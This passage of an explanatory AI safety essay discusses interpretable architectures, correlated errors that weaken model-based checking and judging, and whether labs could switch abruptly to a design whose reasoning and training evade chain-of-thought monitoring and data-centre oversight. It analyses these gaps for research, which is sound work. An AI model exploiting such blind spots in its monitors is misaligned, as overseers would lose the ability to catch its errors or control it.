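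Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". That red line seems to have been more a shared expectation than a written rule. Korbak and colleagues had only recommended that developers consider the effects of their decisions, so a lab could follow the recommendation and still go ahead.

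Sheffield and colleagues want labs to publish the depth of their models. A lab that keeps its architecture secret could give the depth as a multiple of that of a model whose design is public. Pachocki came close to doing this for Astra, but he compared it with GPT-4, and OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. A comparison with Gemma 3 27B would let outsiders work out Astra's actual depth and check whether the next model is deeper. Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more about Astra's architecture.

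## What safety loses when architectures stay the same

Stable architectures help safety because researchers can keep using their interpretability tools and models still have to write down most long reasoning. But labs that avoid new architectures may miss safer ones, models with similar designs may make the same mistakes, and researchers who have studied only one architecture may be unprepared if labs suddenly switch to another.

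### Architectures that are easier to understand

Neurons in a transformer's feed-forward networks are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and letting the features overlap. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features after training. Another option is to change the architecture so that the features overlap less from the start.

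Anthropic tried this in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function, the non-linear step in the feed-forward network, with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of the layer's neuron values. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature in a single neuron survives almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This encourages the model to give each feature its own neuron.

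In blinded tests, people could quickly find an explanation for 60% of the neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. At first the change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step fixed this but undid part of the change, because softmax divides all the values in a layer by the same sum, and rescaling the layer to a standard size cancels that division. A feature that had shrunk because it was spread over many neurons can therefore grow back. Elhage and colleagues found signs that the new function made some features easier to read while hiding others, but they considered it an improvement overall.

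No frontier lab has published a design that uses SoLU. Anthropic keeps Claude's architecture secret, so outsiders can't rule out that Claude uses it. Sparse autoencoders have since made SoLU less attractive, because researchers can apply them to models that are already trained.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

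The team tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks and removed everything a model didn't need for each task. The circuits that remained were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, needs only two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects the opening mark, the other records whether it is single or double, and the head copies that information to the end of the string.

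Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made mistakes on them too, so the team had learned something about ordinary transformers by studying an unusual one.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because chips that are fast at multiplying full matrices gain little from zeros scattered through them. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. If the ratio holds at that size, a weight-sparse model as good as GPT-3 would take between 3×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as a frontier model.

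Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way, but they would like to train weight-sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 for research. They also trained small sparse models together with ordinary ones, using "bridges" that translate between their vectors. In two tests, they changed a concept in the sparse model, and the translated change shifted the ordinary model's prediction in the intended direction. A lab could use a sparse model like this to study one narrow behaviour, such as deception, without changing its main model's architecture.

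A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. This makes weight-sparse models more useful for research, but it doesn't make them cheaper.

Architectural conservatism isn't the main reason labs don't use these designs. Weight-sparse models would be too expensive even for a lab willing to try new architectures. SoLU was an easy change, but its benefit was uncertain. The argument that conservatism harms safety would be stronger if labs were ignoring a design that was both competitive and much easier to understand, but neither of these designs is both.

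Labs are more likely to adopt a small change to the transformer than a new architecture, especially if the change also saves money, as mixture of experts does. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining mixture of experts with sparse weights to save compute and make models easier to interpret.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, which helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, also assumes that the layers fail under different conditions.

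Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

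Similarity between models can bias a model that acts as a judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how similar two models are beyond what their accuracy would predict. In a simplified version of the measure, two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If this actually happens on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%.

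Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly due to the accuracy of the judged models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher than the small Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test.

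Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many similar judges one added, the result would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same measure gave 5.8 for people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Many of the sentences were ones that people themselves disagreed about, so the panel's result may be worse than it would be on questions with clear answers.

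Even low correlations between pairs of models don't guarantee that a large group is safe. Suppose each of three models fails on half the questions, and any two fail together on a quarter, as independent models would. All three might never fail together, or they might fail together on a quarter. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few faulty questions or wrongly graded answers would change it noticeably.

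Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why a checker from another company may not solve the problem. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model and its checker each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts 15% of false claims has about the same effect, lowering it to 8.1%.

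In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' internal vectors it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reading the vectors with probes instead of using the models' written answers reduced the rate of shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

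A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. This check misses cases in which both models get both questions wrong. Gorbett and colleagues point out that models trained to be consistent may make mostly this kind of error.

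Shared weaknesses also matter for security, because an attack that works on one model may work on others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses AI systems that write, defend and test the same software. It cites tests in which programs written by different models failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

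### How much of the similarity comes from architecture

The evidence suggests that shared data and training cause more of these errors than shared architecture does, so building models with different architectures would probably leave most of them in place.

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of architecture. In a second dataset with 349 models, the average pair agreed on 42% of the questions both got wrong. Other things being equal, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company. The dataset's architecture labels seem to follow model families, so a Llama and a Qwen model count as different even though both are transformers. Models with the same label may also have started from the same trained weights. We therefore can't use the 7.6 points to estimate how much a real change of architecture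 would help.

In a preliminary analysis that included Mamba, Goel and colleagues concluded that architectures like it "may not be enough to increase diversity". Consistent with this, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text learn largely similar features.

Other work finds similarities between models that differ even more. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models, checking whether both placed the same items close together. Better language models matched the image models more closely, although the best match was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues suggested that models become more alike because they are all learning about the same world. Kim and colleagues also cite researchers who in 2025 translated embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) from one model to another.

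Post-training may add to the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It lists shared data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the correlations alone can't distinguish between them.

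A better test would train a transformer and a recurrent model on the same data, train a second transformer on different data, and compare the errors of all three. Until somebody does this at a useful scale, we can't rule out that architecture matters for particular kinds of mistakes. For example, a model with a small fixed-size state should make different errors from a transformer when finding a fact in a long text. But a company that wants an independent checker today would probably do better to look for a model trained on different data, use ordinary software tests where it can, or ask people.

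The convergence that makes models fail together also makes interpretability findings easier to reuse. A new architecture that learned entirely different features might provide a more independent check, but researchers would understand it less.

### Preparing for a sudden switch

Safety researchers must also decide how much to study the models that exist and how much to prepare for ones that don't. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for concentrating on what he called prosaic AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can do. It would be prosaic if people built it by extending known methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10% and gave several reasons to prepare for it:

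1. Researchers can start immediately, because they can experiment with existing methods.
2. If prosaic AGI arrives, it may come soon, which leaves little time to prepare.
3. Even an AGI based on a new idea would probably use many of the same techniques.
4. Most proposals for making AI safe depend little on details such as the architecture.

He also argued against waiting for those details. Suppose each possible design needs completely different safety research, and the most likely one has a probability of 25%. If researchers work on that one now, they have a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

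Events since then have mostly supported his view. In June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI on human preferences. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, and labs later used it to turn transformers into chatbots. So at least one important safety method kept working after a complete change of architecture.

Steven Byrnes thinks the next change will be much larger. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. Byrnes takes these two facts as proof that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, although nobody knows how it works.

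He expects AI based on such an algorithm to need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming chip to train a system to human level. He guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would take at most 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years.

Byrnes expects so little research mainly because he thinks intelligence has a simple core. He also points out that language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself. A system that reached human level this way could probably keep improving. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

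If he is right, safety researchers would have to prepare while the new design still looked unimportant. They might not be able to read the system's chain of thought, since it wouldn't have learned to reason by predicting human writing. Test results could also become outdated quickly, because the system would keep learning after testing. Governments that monitor large data centres might not notice the system.

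Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau, but said they would always be weaker than people in some respects, especially on tasks unlike anything in their training data. Recent progress makes this second claim harder to defend, and Byrnes acknowledged that he would probably not have predicted how much language models could already do.

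Labs could switch architectures suddenly even if the new design were less efficient than the one Byrnes imagines, because they already have the chips for large training runs. The larger model in the 2017 transformer paper took about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took more than 10,000 times as much three years later. A lab that can now complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days could repeat GPT-3's training in under seven hours. It could test a new design at every power of ten from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days, then start the full run.

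The switch would take longer in practice, because the calculation leaves out the engineering work. That work also makes Scott Alexander's estimate of a few months doubtful. Still, Moonshot went from Kimi Linear to Kimi K3, which is nearly 60 times as large, in only about nine months.

Safety research might not lag far behind a new architecture, because much of the seven years it took to find readable features in large transformers went into inventing methods that researchers now have. Two teams published interpretability tests on Mamba within about five months of its release. But Mamba still learns from human text and predicts one token at a time, so those tests are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on a brain-like system.

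It is also hard to do useful research on a design nobody has invented. Byrnes gets around this by studying the human brain, since it already exists. He has tried to work out how the brain's reward system makes people care about each other, and is now applying the results to reinforcement learning in general. That work could be useful even if he is wrong about the next architecture, because labs already train language models with reinforcement learning.

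How much effort such work deserves depends mainly on how likely a radical switch is. If every doubling of effort on a problem is worth the same, each possible future should get a share of the effort equal to its probability. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a very different design will replace language models should want about 10% of safety research to prepare for it. Byrnes estimates that the current share is probably below 5%. This rule applies only if research on both futures is equally useful, but research on an unknown design is probably less useful.

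Researchers can also prepare for smaller changes by testing new safety methods on more than one architecture from the start. Open-weight hybrids, diffusion models and looped models are already available. A method that works on all of them is more likely to work on the next design. If it fails on one, researchers have time to find out why.
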